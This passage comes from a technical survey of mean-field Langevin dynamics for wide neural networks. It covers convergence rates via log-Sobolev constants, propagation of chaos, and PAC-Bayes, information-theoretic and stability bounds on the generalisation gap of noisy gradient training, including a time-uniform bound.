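Setting π = ν\* bounds the excess free energy of ν from above. Taking the tangent at ν\* instead bounds it from below. Together they give what Chizat calls the entropy sandwich:

τ KL(ν‖ν\*) ≤ F₁(ν) − F₁(ν\*) ≤ τ KL(ν‖ν̂).

In an ordinary Langevin diffusion both inequalities are equalities, because ν̂ does not change. In the one-weight model with τ = 0.1, a network that starts from q₁ has an excess free energy of 0.45, which lies between the lower bound of 0.041 and the upper bound of 5.

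The remaining steps follow the earlier proof for fixed landscapes. The free energy falls at a rate of τ² times the relative Fisher information of ν with respect to ν̂. Suppose that every local Gibbs distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant α. This is the uniform log-Sobolev assumption. Then

dF₁/dt = −τ² I(ν‖ν̂) ≤ −2ατ² KL(ν‖ν̂) ≤ −2ατ (F₁(ν) − F₁(ν\*)),

and the excess free energy shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2ατt). The upper half of the sandwich supplies the last step.

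Convergence can be much faster than the guaranteed rate. In the one-weight model α = 1, so the guaranteed rate at τ = 0.1 is 0.2, but the excess free energy from the usual start falls at a rate of 2.2. Fitting the data moves the average output quickly towards its target. The slower rate applies to other changes in the shape of ν, which don't affect the output.

### What a lower temperature costs

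For the logistic loss, Chizat bounds α explicitly. Suppose that ψ always lies between −1 and 1, as with a tanh unit. Then V does too, and the factor exp(−V/τ) varies by at most exp(2/τ) over all possible weights. A perturbation result of Holley and Stroock states that multiplying a density by such a factor reduces its log-Sobolev constant by at most the same ratio. The Gaussian q₁ has constant 1/s², so

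α ≥ exp(−2/τ)/s².

With s = 1 and m = 1,000, this gives:

| τ | β | Lower bound on α | Time for the excess to fall by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.018 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column gives upper bounds, with time measured on the clock that runs m times faster. They are useless when τ is below about 0.2, but they do not depend on the number of neurons. Applying the same perturbation argument to the whole weight vector gives the constant exp(−m/τ), which in the third row is exp(−10,000) instead of exp(−20). Width helps because a neuron that crosses a barrier changes the loss by only about 1/m, so the barrier is small relative to the temperature.

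A finite step size makes the dependence on α worse. Nitanda and colleagues prove that reaching a free energy within ε of the minimum takes on the order of 1/(εα²τ²) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. When α is 2 × 10⁻⁹, the factor 1/α² is more than 10¹⁷.

They also found a way to measure progress without knowing the minimum. For a fixed training set, τ KL(ν‖ν̂) is exactly the duality gap, the difference between F₁(ν) and a lower bound on F₁ computable from the network's outputs. They tested this by training 1,000 tanh neurons at τ = 0.01 to imitate another network, using 1,000 examples with five inputs each. By the end of training, the estimated upper and lower values were close. Yet for squared loss at this temperature, even with labels no larger than 1, Chizat's bound on α contains a factor of exp(−400). The bound is therefore a poor guide to how hard this problem was, although the estimates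 of the gap relied on approximations of the entropy and of an integral.

Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, found that near the minimiser the χ²-divergence, E_ν\*[(ν/ν\* − 1)²], falls at a rate that approaches 2τ times the Poincaré constant of ν\* alone. This constant is never smaller than the log-Sobolev constant, and the rate cannot be improved when the landscape is fixed. But barriers between separated clusters of neurons make the rate exponentially small in 1/τ.

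The region where the result applies may also be tiny. Its size is given explicitly for squared loss. In the one-weight model at τ = 0.1, even if the variance is already right, the mean must start within about 0.025 of its final value of 0.909 to guarantee half of the full rate. Training from a standard initialisation would first have to reach that region, which the result does not guarantee.

### The bias from entropy, and annealing

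When V is smooth, the entropy term raises the minimum free energy, and so the loss at the minimum, by at most about (D/2)τ ln(1/τ), plus terms of order τ. Without noise, the best distribution may put all its probability on a few weight settings, which makes its KL divergence from q₁ infinite. Chizat therefore replaces each of these points with a Gaussian of width σ. This raises the loss by an amount of order Dσ² and makes the divergence finite, at about D ln(1/σ). Choosing σ² close to τ gives the bound. Lowering τ reduces this bias nearly in proportion, but the guaranteed training time grows exponentially in 1/τ.

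Chizat also proves that annealing can remove the bias completely if weight decay is fixed and the temperature is τ = a/ln t. The constant a must exceed the one in the exponent of the log-Sobolev bound, which is 2 for the bounded neurons above. The network then stays close to the minimiser for the current temperature, with an error that falls as a power of t. That minimiser approaches the noiseless optimum much more slowly, and the total excess loss is of order (ln ln t)/ln t. The temperature takes more than exp(20), or about 5 × 10⁸, units of time to fall to 0.1. When the landscape is fixed, cooling faster can prevent convergence, so the schedule can't be improved in general.

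A faster cooling schedule can still help in practice. Chizat moved 50 particles on a two-dimensional torus to match a target made of 10 points, a convex problem of the same form as training a wide network. The temperature at iteration t was 20/(t + 1), and the noise stopped at iteration 800. Over 10 runs, annealing consistently reached lower values than noiseless descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima. The theorem does not cover this schedule, and the test did not involve a neural network.

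### How finitely many neurons follow the limit

We can compare a real network of m neurons with the infinite-width limit by pairing each neuron with a copy that has the same initial weights and the same noise. The copy moves in the landscape of the infinite network, while the real neuron moves in the landscape of the m neurons. The copies are independent of each other, so if the real neurons stay close to their copies, they are nearly independent too. This property is called propagation of chaos.

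Sampling initially makes the two landscapes differ by about 1/√m. This difference separates each neuron from its twin, which changes the landscape further, so the gap can keep growing. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen bound this gap after time T by roughly exp(CT) × √(D/m) when the step size is small, where C is a constant. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari removed the dependence on D for bounded activations, including in a version with injected noise whose variance per weight shrinks as 1/D. A bound that grows exponentially with time is of little use over the long runs that low temperatures require.

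In the long run a better comparison is available, and it uses the same tangent inequality as the sandwich. Take the tangent at ν\*, evaluate it at the distribution of the m actual neurons and average over any distribution p of whole networks. This gives

F(p) ≥ F₁(ν\*) + (τ/m) KL(p‖ν\*ᵐ).

Let p be the Gibbs distribution g. Since g minimises F, its free energy is at most that of ν\*ᵐ, which for half the squared error is F₁(ν\*) + v/(2m). Therefore

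KL(g‖ν\*ᵐ) ≤ v/(2τ).

The bound covers all m neurons together and does not grow with m. If v = 1 and τ = 0.1, it is 5 whether the network has a thousand neurons or a million. It also contains no log-Sobolev constant. In *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality*, Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024) credit this improvement to earlier work by Nitanda.

Their own result concerns how fast a finite network reaches g. They prove that g satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with a constant that does not depend on m. The proof constructs a map that turns a standard Gaussian into g while stretching distances by a bounded factor, and uses propagation of chaos to keep that factor independent of m. The constant is singly exponential in the strength of the data term, whereas an earlier proof gave a doubly exponential one. The new proof also covers ReLU units whose output weights stay fixed.

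Chewi and colleagues' bound still worsens rapidly as the temperature τ falls. For two-layer networks, its exponent grows like 1/τ² if the weight decay is fixed. If the decay weakens with τ to preserve the initial Gaussian, the exponent grows like 1/τ⁵, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32. In Chizat's bound for the infinite network, halving the temperature only doubles the exponent. Chewi and colleagues also discuss a concurrent result by Wang that keeps the finite network's constant closer to the limiting one. It applies only when the width m exceeds a threshold inversely proportional to the limiting log-Sobolev constant, so the required width may be exponential in 1/τ.

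A constant independent of m leads to error bounds that hold at all times. Short-time bounds cover early training, and convergence to g covers the rest. Averages over neurons still fluctuate by about 1/√m, but the distribution of any single neuron can be much closer to ν\*. In the one-weight model with τ = 0.1, dividing the bound of 5 among 1,000 neurons gives a divergence of at most 0.005 for each, while the exact value is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The exact value falls as 1/m² and the bound as 1/m. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) studies this faster convergence and notes that previous work had not addressed whether it holds uniformly in time for mean-field Langevin dynamics.

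Without injected noise, a bound that holds uniformly in time needs another source of stability. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), Tsipory and colleagues obtain it by assuming that the infinite network's loss converges. "Weak" means that the bound applies to averages over neurons, not to the distance between each neuron and its twin.

### Feature learning and the number of examples

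Under the averaging scaling, the weights of each neuron move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens. The hidden units can therefore change which features of the input they respond to, which they hardly do in lazy training. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that, with a suitable scaling of the initial weights, a single run can begin in the lazy regime and later leave it.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen tested feature selection on two classes of Gaussian inputs that differ only in their variance along an unknown subspace. With 320 input dimensions, 60 of them relevant, a network of 800 ReLU neurons reached a very small population loss after long stretches in which the loss barely changed, and the limiting equation predicted the curves well. They also proved that, for a simpler bounded activation, SGD reaches nearly the lowest possible loss with a number of examples proportional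 to the input dimension. The number of neurons must be at least proportional to the dimension, but adding more does not increase the number of examples needed.

This sample-size result assumes a very symmetric data distribution and a relevant subspace that makes up a fixed fraction of the input dimensions. It also assumes no injected noise, so it gives no temperature at which feature learning works. For noisy training on general data, the available theorem allows a run time exponential in D. Since each step uses a new example, the number of examples may be exponential too.

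Most of the convergence theory also excludes the networks people usually train. It covers one hidden layer, usually with bounded, smooth neurons. Chizat can replace boundedness with a condition on how V grows, which the neuron ψ = (θ·x)² satisfies if the weight decay is strong. A standard ReLU network with trainable output weights satisfies neither condition. Chizat adds that the proof depends entirely on noise, so it can't explain why noiseless training often succeeds, and that the entropy term might worsen the learned network's predictions. Tsipory and colleagues describe convergence under milder assumptions as largely open.

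## How does a temperature become a bound on the generalisation gap?

A network's training error is usually lower than its population error because training fits the weights to the same examples used to measure the training error. If we fixed the weights before collecting the data, the training error would equal the population error on average, with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or about 0.002 for n = 50,000 examples. A systematic gap can therefore arise only if the weights depend on the training set.

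Injected noise limits how much the weights depend on the training set. If two training sets lead to overlapping distributions over weights, it is impossible to be sure from the final weights alone which set produced them. At β = 0 the weights are independent of the data, and as β rises they can depend on it more. The bounds in this section use different measures of this dependence, but all of them loosen as β rises.

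Below, gap(w) is the generalisation gap at weights w, measured with an error that lies between 0 and 1 on each example and may differ from the training loss.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

Choose a reference distribution q and a number γ > 0 before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution p over weights satisfies

E_p[gap] ≤ (KL(p‖q) + ln(1/δ))/γ + γ/(8n).

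This is a PAC-Bayes bound. Its proof starts from the change-of-measure inequality, which holds for any function φ of the weights:

E_p[φ] ≤ KL(p‖q) + ln E_q[exp(φ)].

With φ = −βL, this is the earlier result that the free energy is at least −(ln Z)/β. For the PAC-Bayes bound, we set φ = γ gap(w). The last term then contains q but not p, so a single bound on it holds for every p.

For fixed weights, the training error is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the mean of exp(γ gap(w)) over training sets is at most exp(γ²/(8n)). Because the reference q must be fixed before the training set is seen, we can swap the order of averaging over weights and training sets, and the same limit applies to the mean of E_q[exp(γ gap)]. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1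 − δ, the last term, ln E_q[exp(γ gap)], is at most γ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ), and dividing by γ gives the bound.

The best choice of γ gives √((KL(p‖q) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), but it depends on the divergence KL(p‖q), which we know only after training. The usual remedy is to fix a grid of γ values in advance, which loosens the bound slightly. *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proves a version in which the grid adds a term ln ln M, where M is an upper limit on the divergence.

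With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is about 0.03 if KL(p‖q) + ln(1/δ) is 100. If the sum is 25,000, half the number of examples, the bound is 0.5, which is vacuous for balanced binary classification.

### The free energy as a PAC-Bayes objective

Moving the training error to the other side gives

E_p[population error] ≤ E_p[training error] + KL(p‖q)/γ + ln(1/δ)/γ + γ/(8n).

If the training loss is the error itself and γ = β, the first two terms on the right are the free energy F(p). The other two don't depend on p, so the Gibbs distribution, which minimises F(p), has the lowest bound of all distributions over weights. Harel and colleagues call this a classic result and connect it with McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound. Catoni's 2007 monograph on the subject has "the thermodynamics of statistical learning" in its title.

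The argument needs a small change for the logistic loss. In binary classification a misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so the training error is at most L/ln 2. Setting γ = β ln 2 turns the right-hand side into

F(p)/ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/(β ln 2) + β ln 2/(8n),

and the Gibbs distribution minimises this too.

The bound also contains a trade-off in temperature. In the simpler version, where the loss is the error, raising β lowers the minimum free energy at a rate of KL(g‖q)/β² but increases β/(8n). With the ln(1/δ) term included, the two effects balance when β² = 8n(KL(g‖q) + ln(1/δ)). If KL(g‖q) + ln(1/δ) is 100 at that point and n = 50,000, then β ≈ 6,300.

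### Mutual information

PAC-Bayes lets us choose the reference. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, in effect use the best possible one, which is the distribution of the learned weights averaged over all training sets. The average KL divergence from it is the mutual information I between the training set and the weights. For errors between 0 and 1, their bound is

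|E[gap]| ≤ √(I/(2n)),

where the average is over training sets as well as runs. The proof again uses the change-of-measure inequality, this time on pairs of a training set and a weight vector. It compares the true pairs with pairs in which the weights come from an unrelated training set. No grid is necessary here, because I doesn't vary with the training set. To guarantee an average gap below 0.05 with 50,000 examples, I must be at most 250 nats, or about 360 bits.

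Computing I requires knowing the distribution the data come from, but for any reference q, the average of KL(p‖q) is an upper bound on I, because it equals I plus a non-negative term. Xu and Raginsky use this bound to derive the Gibbs distribution another way. They start by minimising the mean loss plus I/β, then replace I with its upper bound, which gives the free energy that the Gibbs distribution minimises.

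Without noise, the mutual information I between the training data and the learned weights can be infinite when the weights are continuous. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) note in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* that this happens even for some algorithms that provably generalise. A vacuous bound at zero temperature is therefore not evidence that the generalisation gap is large.

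### How far one example can move the Gibbs distribution

For the Gibbs distribution, we can calculate the dependence on the data directly. Suppose the training loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and let g′ be the Gibbs distribution after we replace one training example. The replacement changes βL(w) by something between −β/n and β/n. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to this change, gives

KL(g‖g′) ≤ (2β/n)²/8 = β²/(2n²).

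By Pinsker's inequality, the expected error on any given example then changes by at most √(KL(g‖g′)/2) = β/(2n). This property is called uniform stability. It limits the gap because a training example and a fresh example differ only in whether training used them, and replacing one with the other has little effect. Therefore

|E[gap]| ≤ β/(2n).

Xu and Raginsky credit this bound to a 2016 paper by Raginsky, Rakhlin, Tsao, Wu and Xu. Their own route goes through mutual information. Replacing one example changes the logarithm of the Gibbs density by at most 2β/n, so replacing all n changes it by at most 2β. Hence I ≤ 2β, and the gap is at most √(β/n). For β = 10,000 and n = 50,000, the stability bound is 0.1 and the information bound is 0.45. At β = n, which corresponds to the Bayesian posterior when the loss is a log loss, the stability bound reaches 0.5. (Maurer and colleagues' bound is meant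 for temperatures below this.)

These results hold for any architecture, number of weights and shape of the loss, provided that the training loss is bounded and training has reached the Gibbs distribution. The first condition excludes the logistic loss, which is unbounded. If the loss ranges up to C instead of 1, the stability bound becomes βC/(2n).

Raginsky and colleagues allow unbounded losses, but their SGLD bound has the larger term (β+d)²/(ρn), where ρ is the spectral gap. An unbounded loss can change a lot if the weights move far, so they use Wasserstein distance to measure the effect of replacing an example. The gradient of ln(g/g′) is β/n times the difference between two examples' gradients, which makes the relative Fisher information small. A log-Sobolev inequality then implies that the Wasserstein distance is also small.

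The conversion fails when barriers separate the basins, because replacing one example can move a little probability between basins that are far apart. This hardly matters if the loss is bounded, since a small shift in probability can then change the average loss only slightly, however far apart the basins are.

### Counting information along the training path

Most real runs stop long before they reach the Gibbs distribution. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bound the gap at any step by adding up how much each update so far can reveal about the training data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits them with starting this line of work.

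The final weights can't reveal more than the whole path of weights, and the information in the path is the sum of what each step adds, given the steps before it. Once we know the previous weights, a step is a gradient signal hidden in Gaussian noise. If no gradient is longer than G, the signal has length at most ηG, and the noise has variance 2η/β per weight. The most that such a step can reveal is

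(d/2) ln(1 + βηG²/(2d)) ≤ βηG²/4.

After training time t = kη the total is at most βG²t/4, so

|E[gap]| ≤ G√(βt/(8n)).

Weight decay adds nothing to the sum because it depends on the weights and not directly on the data. The bound requires that the choice of minibatches not depend on the weights, though it may depend on the data. The bound also applies to averages of the weights along the path, since these are functions of the path.

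With G = 1, β = 10,000 and n = 50,000, the bound reaches 0.5 at t = 10, which is 10,000 steps at η = 0.001. If the step size shrinks like 1/k, where k is the step number, the bound grows like √ln k. In Pensia and colleagues' SGLD example, the noise variance equals the step size, which corresponds to β = 2 in this notation. The original SGLD has β = n.

This calculation counts the whole gradient as information about the training set, although much of the gradient would be the same for any other training set from the same source. Mou and colleagues avoid this in one of their two bounds by comparing runs on two training sets that differ in a single example. The gradients of the training loss then differ by at most D/n, where D is the largest difference between two examples' gradients. They follow the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over weights,

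H = ½ ∫ (√p − √p′)² dw,

which starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most βD²/(8n²). For the continuous diffusion, this gives

E[gap] ≤ (D/n)√(βt/2).

This argument depends on the noise. Mou and colleagues describe a run that comes close to a ridge between two minima. Without noise, replacing one training example may send the run down the other side. Noise makes the side random, so the replacement only slightly changes the probability of each.

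If no gradient is longer than 1, D is at most 2. With the same β and n as before, this bound is 0.009 at t = 10 and reaches 0.5 at about t = 31,000. The discretised algorithm has a bound of the same order when it uses full gradients. But when each minibatch is a single example, the 1/n rate requires steps no larger than (ln 2)/(βD²), which is about 0.00002 here. Larger steps may each add an amount of order 1/n to the bound, which then becomes vacuous within one pass through the data.

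The other bound of Mou and colleagues uses PAC-Bayes, with the initial Gaussian as the reference and matching weight decay. They show that

d/dt KL(pₜ‖q) ≤ −KL(pₜ‖q)/(2βs²) + (β/2) E[‖∇L‖²].

The gradient moves the distribution away from the reference, while the noise and weight decay bring it back. Solving the inequality gives a sum of squared gradients in which older steps count for less. The resulting bound uses the average along the path instead of the largest possible gradient, but it now falls only as 1/√n. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to the training of generative models.

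The discount for older steps is weak at low temperature. With s = 5 and β = 10,000, a step's contribution takes 500,000 units of time, or 500 million steps at η = 0.001, to fall by a factor of e.

### Replacing the gradient norm

Later bounds keep the factor βη for each step but multiply it by something smaller than the largest squared gradient. *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (Li, Luo and Qiao, 2019) uses squared gradient norms from the actual run and keeps the 1/n rate.

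Negrea and co-authors (2019), whose method Haghifam and colleagues describe, use a reference that has seen all the training examples except one. It predicts each update from the average gradient of the others, so the prediction is wrong only by

(1/n) × (gradient of the missing example − average gradient of the others).

Each step adds a divergence of βη/4 times the squared length of this vector. If all the examples pull the weights in the same direction, the step adds nothing, however long the gradient is. *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* (Banerjee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists a 1/√n rate among the limitations of this method, but Haghifam and colleagues quote a version for full gradients that falls as 1/(n − 1).

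Haghifam and colleagues go further by letting the reference learn during training. They draw two candidates for one place in the training set and choose between them at random. The reference knows both candidates and all the other examples, but not which candidate training uses. At each step it predicts the update with a weighted average of the two candidates' gradients. The weights come from a hypothesis test on the path so far, which checks which candidate explains the past updates better. The step adds

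(βη/(4n²)) × ‖difference between the candidates' gradients‖² × (weight on the wrong candidate)².

Once the test has identified the right candidate, the sum practically stops growing. A large difference between the gradients adds more to the sum when it occurs, but it also lets the test identify the right candidate sooner.

They compared the three bounds at the end of training on MNIST, images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

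| Network and data | Actual gap | Li and colleagues | Negrea and co-authors | Haghifam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.009 | 6.0 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.037 | 6.0 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.329 | 208 | 41 | 0.72 |

The bound depends heavily on which gradient quantity is used, but even the best bound is 30 to 50 times the actual gap on MNIST. It comes closest to the gap on CIFAR-10, where the network overfits badly. The test made almost no errors there after 600 iterations, and the bound levelled off. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the test did only slightly better than guessing, so the bound stayed close to that of Negrea and co-authors.

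Calculating the newest bound requires tracking the gradient of a held-out example during training. Anyone with enough held-out examples can measure the test error directly, so these bounds are more useful for explaining generalisation than for certifying a particular network.

Banerjee and colleagues obtain a 1/n rate for minibatches of any size up to n/2, using the difference between gradients instead of their norm. Their theorem requires the noise to be large compared with the differences between examples' gradients, which for SGLD means βηD² ≤ 1/4. At β = 10,000 and D = 1, the step size can be at most 0.000025, although they write that it needn't be tiny. The restriction disappears only if the temperature rises with the step size.

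### Why the sums keep growing

A path-based sum can keep rising long after the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. For the quadratic loss with curvature 1 in each of 1,000 directions, β = 10,000 and s = 5, the KL divergence of the weights from the reference is about 5,700 in the long run. With 50,000 examples, the PAC-Bayes bound on the gap is then about 0.24, ignoring ln(1/δ).

The noise keeps pushing the weights away from the minimum, so the gradient never settles to zero. The gradient's mean square is 1,000/β = 0.1, so the PAC-Bayes sum of Mou and colleagues grows by (β/2) × 0.1 = 500 per unit of time. Every 11 units of time, the sum grows by as much as the entire true divergence, and it levels off only at about 250 million.

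Cooling doesn't reduce the sum near a minimum, because the mean squared gradient there is proportional to 1/β, which cancels the factor of β.

The sum is so much larger than the divergence because it measures what the whole path reveals about the data, whereas training returns only the final weights. Later noise erases much of what earlier steps revealed, but the sum barely accounts for this. Many steps also reveal the same facts about the data, and the sum counts those facts every time if the reference isn't updated using the path.

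### Bounds that stop growing with time

Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, use the noise to bring the distributions of two runs closer together. The runs again use training sets that differ in one example, with minibatches of size b. A minibatch omits that example with probability 1 − b/n. Both runs then follow the same equation, and a suitable Wasserstein distance between their distributions shrinks by a constant factor. When the minibatch contains the example, the distance grows by at most 2Gη. The shrinking offsets the growth, so the distance stays bounded however long training runs.

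For losses with bounded gradients and added weight decay, the bound is of order b/n + √(ηd), where the second term comes from the finite step size. With full gradients, every step uses the differing example, so the argument fails and the bound grows with time again. To make the √(ηd) term small enough, Farghly and Rebeschini suggest a step size proportional to 1/(n²d). For 50,000 examples, a million weights and a proportionality constant of 1, this step size is 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

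The constants are a bigger problem. Let M limit how fast the gradient changes and let c be the weight-decay coefficient. If c is below M, the time that two runs need to come together contains the factor

exp(2βG²(M − c)/c²).

Weight decay that matches the initialisation has c = 1/(βs²), so the exponent grows roughly as β³. Even at β = 10, with G, M and s all equal to 1, the factor is e¹⁸⁰⁰. The factor disappears when c is at least M, but then the loss plus weight decay is convex. Farghly and Rebeschini also treat losses with unbounded gradients, if the loss rises steeply at large weights. In general, the constants in that case grow exponentially with the number of weights.

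Futami and Fujisawa (2023) also have a bound that doesn't grow with time. According to the comparison by Harel and colleagues, it contains a factor of exp(8βC), where C is an upper limit on the loss, and it still depends on the gradients along the path. With C = 1 and β = 10, the factor is about 5 × 10³⁴. Such factors arise from using the Holley–Stroock argument to bound a log-Sobolev constant. Harel and colleagues avoid them because their argument only requires the distribution to approach its stationary state, at any speed.

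The table compares how the bounds scale, omitting constants and logarithms. Where a bound relies on weight decay, the decay matches the initialisation.

| Bound | β | n | Training time t | Dimension | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, bounded loss (Xu and Raginsky) | β or √β | 1/n or 1/√n | None, but only after convergence | None | None |
| Gibbs, unbounded loss (Raginsky and colleagues) | (β+d)²/ρ | 1/n | None, but only after convergence | Explicit, and through ρ | Limits on growth |
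| Information along the path (Pensia and colleagues) | √β | 1/√n | √t | Through gradients | Largest norm |
| Stability (Mou and colleagues) | √β | 1/n | √t | Through gradients | Largest difference |
| PAC-Bayes along the path (Mou and colleagues) | √β, later β | 1/√n | √t, levelling off after about βs² | Through gradients | Mean squared norm |
| Reference missing one example (Negrea and co-authors) | √β | 1/n with full gradients | √t | Through gradients | Difference from the other examples |
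| Reference that learns (Haghifam and colleagues) | √β | 1/n | Grows until the test succeeds | Through gradients | Difference between two candidates |
| Contraction (Farghly and Rebeschini) | Exponential | 1/n, plus √(ηd) | None | √d, or exponential if gradients are unbounded | Largest norm |
| Futami and Fujisawa | β exp(8βC) | 1/√n | None | Through gradients | Mean squared norm |

Dependence "through gradients" can be strong because, in the standard parameterisation, the squared gradient grows in proportion to the width m. However, the training time in the theorem of Tsipory and colleagues is only of order n/m. If both scalings hold, βG²t is of order βn at any width. The information bound of Pensia and colleagues is then of order √β, which is vacuous at any useful temperature, while the stability bound of Mou and colleagues is of order √(β/n).

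## Can the gap be bounded at every moment of training?

The bounds that add up information along the training path grow with time, and those for the Gibbs distribution apply only after convergence. Harel and colleagues prove a bound with neither limitation. Suppose the weights follow the Langevin diffusion, start from the reference distribution q, and have the weight decay that preserves q. Then at any time t, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

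E_pₜ[gap] ≤ √( (βE_q[L] + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where pₜ is the distribution of the weights at time t and E_q[L] is the average training loss at initialisation. The right-hand side contains no training time, convergence rate, number of weights or gradient norm, and it is computable before training starts. As before, the gap can count mistakes even if training uses the log loss. (The paper's abstract has n in place of 2n, which is a looser statement.)

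### The proof

PAC-Bayes bounds the average gap in terms of KL(pₜ‖q), so it is enough to show that this divergence never exceeds βE_q[L]. The first step splits it by inserting the Gibbs distribution g. Since ln(g/q) = −βL − ln Z,

KL(pₜ‖q) = E_pₜ[ln(pₜ/g)] + E_pₜ[ln(g/q)] = KL(pₜ‖g) − βE_pₜ[L] − ln Z.

By the second law, KL(pₜ‖g) is at most its initial value, which is KL(q‖g) because training starts from q. The formula for ln(g/q) also gives this initial value:

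KL(q‖g) = βE_q[L] + ln Z.

Substituting it cancels the partition function Z, which nobody can compute for a realistic network. What remains is

KL(pₜ‖q) ≤ β(E_q[L] − E_pₜ[L]).

The loss is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves KL(pₜ‖q) ≤ βE_q[L]. Inserting this into the PAC-Bayes bound completes the proof.

The inequality before the last step comes from rearranging the statement that the free energy at time t is at most its initial value. It means that the distribution can move away from the reference by at most β times the fall in average loss.

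The bound needs no grid of γ values, because an upper limit on the divergence is available before training. If E_q[L] varies between training sets, the bound should instead use a constant that E_q[L] never exceeds.

For a binary classifier whose initial outputs are close to zero, the log loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is then at most β ln 2 nats, or β bits, so on average the weights carry at most β bits of information about the training set at any moment. Storing n random binary labels takes n bits, so the theorem rules out full memorisation when β is well below n.

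### What the bound gives in numbers

With an initial loss of 0.69, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average gap is:

| β | Bound |
|---|---|
| n = 10,000 | 0.59 (vacuous) |
| n/2 = 5,000 | 0.42 |
| n/10 = 1,000 | 0.19 |
| n/100 = 100 | 0.06 |

The bound falls below 0.5 at β ≈ 0.72n. Halving the bound requires a temperature about four times higher. The confidence level hardly affects it, because ln(1/δ) is only 3.

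The initial loss matters more. Under standard initialisation, the outputs of a very wide network have mean zero and a variance of order one, so the average log loss is also of order one. With ten classes it is about 2.3, and the bound at β = n/10 rises to 0.34. Large initial weights can make the bound useless. The bound also depends on dimension if the initial loss does. In the earlier quadratic example with 1,000 directions, β = 10,000 and s = 5, the average initial loss is 12,500, so the theorem limits the divergence to 125 million, although its long-run value is only about 5,700.

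A sharper PAC-Bayes inequality helps when the training error is small. Harel and colleagues show that

kl(average training error ‖ average population error) ≤ (βE_q[L] + ln(n/δ))/n,

where kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins with these probabilities of heads. At zero training error, the limit on the population error is approximately 1 − exp(−βE_q[L]/n). In the example above, this gives 0.50 at β = n, 0.29 at n/2 and 0.07 at n/10.

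### What the proof discards

The second law guarantees only that the distribution moves no further from g, so the proof gives no credit for any approach to g. Maurer and colleagues recover this loss. Let λₜ be the fraction of the initial divergence from g that remains at time t, that is, KL(pₜ‖g)/KL(q‖g). Repeating the first step of the proof with this fraction gives

KL(pₜ‖q) ≤ λₜ βE_q[L] + (1 − λₜ)(−ln Z).

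At the start of training, λₜ = 1 and the limit is the one in the theorem. If training converges to g, λₜ falls to zero and the limit falls to −ln Z, which is β times the minimum free energy. For example, if this minimum is 0.2, the initial loss is 0.69 and β = n/2, the bound on the gap falls from 0.42 to about 0.22 during training.

The improvement has two drawbacks. Knowing λₜ requires a convergence rate, such as exp(−2αt/β) from a log-Sobolev inequality, and barriers can make that rate extremely slow. The partition function also reappears and has to be estimated.

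### One run instead of the average over runs

The theorem so far concerns the gap averaged over many runs on the same training set. An average gap of 0.19 is compatible with 19% of runs having a gap near 1 and the rest having none. For a single run, Harel and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the run,

gap(wₜ) ≤ √( (β L_max + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where L_max is the largest loss possible at initialisation. The proof has the same steps, but it uses the largest value of ln(pₜ/q) instead of the average.

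This is a much stronger requirement. Gaussian initial weights can be arbitrarily large, so the log loss has no maximum and the single-run bound is infinite. Confining the weights to a box makes L_max finite, but L_max may then grow with the number of weights. At n = 10,000 and β = n/10, even an L_max of 10 gives a bound of 0.71. One remedy is to train on a loss with a fixed upper limit.

Tsipory and colleagues extend the divergence bound to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes both the KL divergence and the largest log-ratio. Their lemma for wide networks builds on this extension and uses exponential averages of the initial loss instead of its maximum.

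For a given training set, the averaged bound holds at every time simultaneously, because PAC-Bayes covers all distributions at once. The single-run bound holds at one time fixed in advance. Neither covers a checkpoint chosen by watching the run, because its weights don't follow pₜ for any fixed t. Dupuis, Viallard and co-authors (2024) bound the gap at all times up to t simultaneously, but Harel and colleagues note that this kind of bound grows with t.

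### Why a good start and a good end are not enough

A network that generalises at initialisation and again after convergence need not generalise in between. Harel and colleagues give a counterexample, and the following process has the same divergences as theirs.

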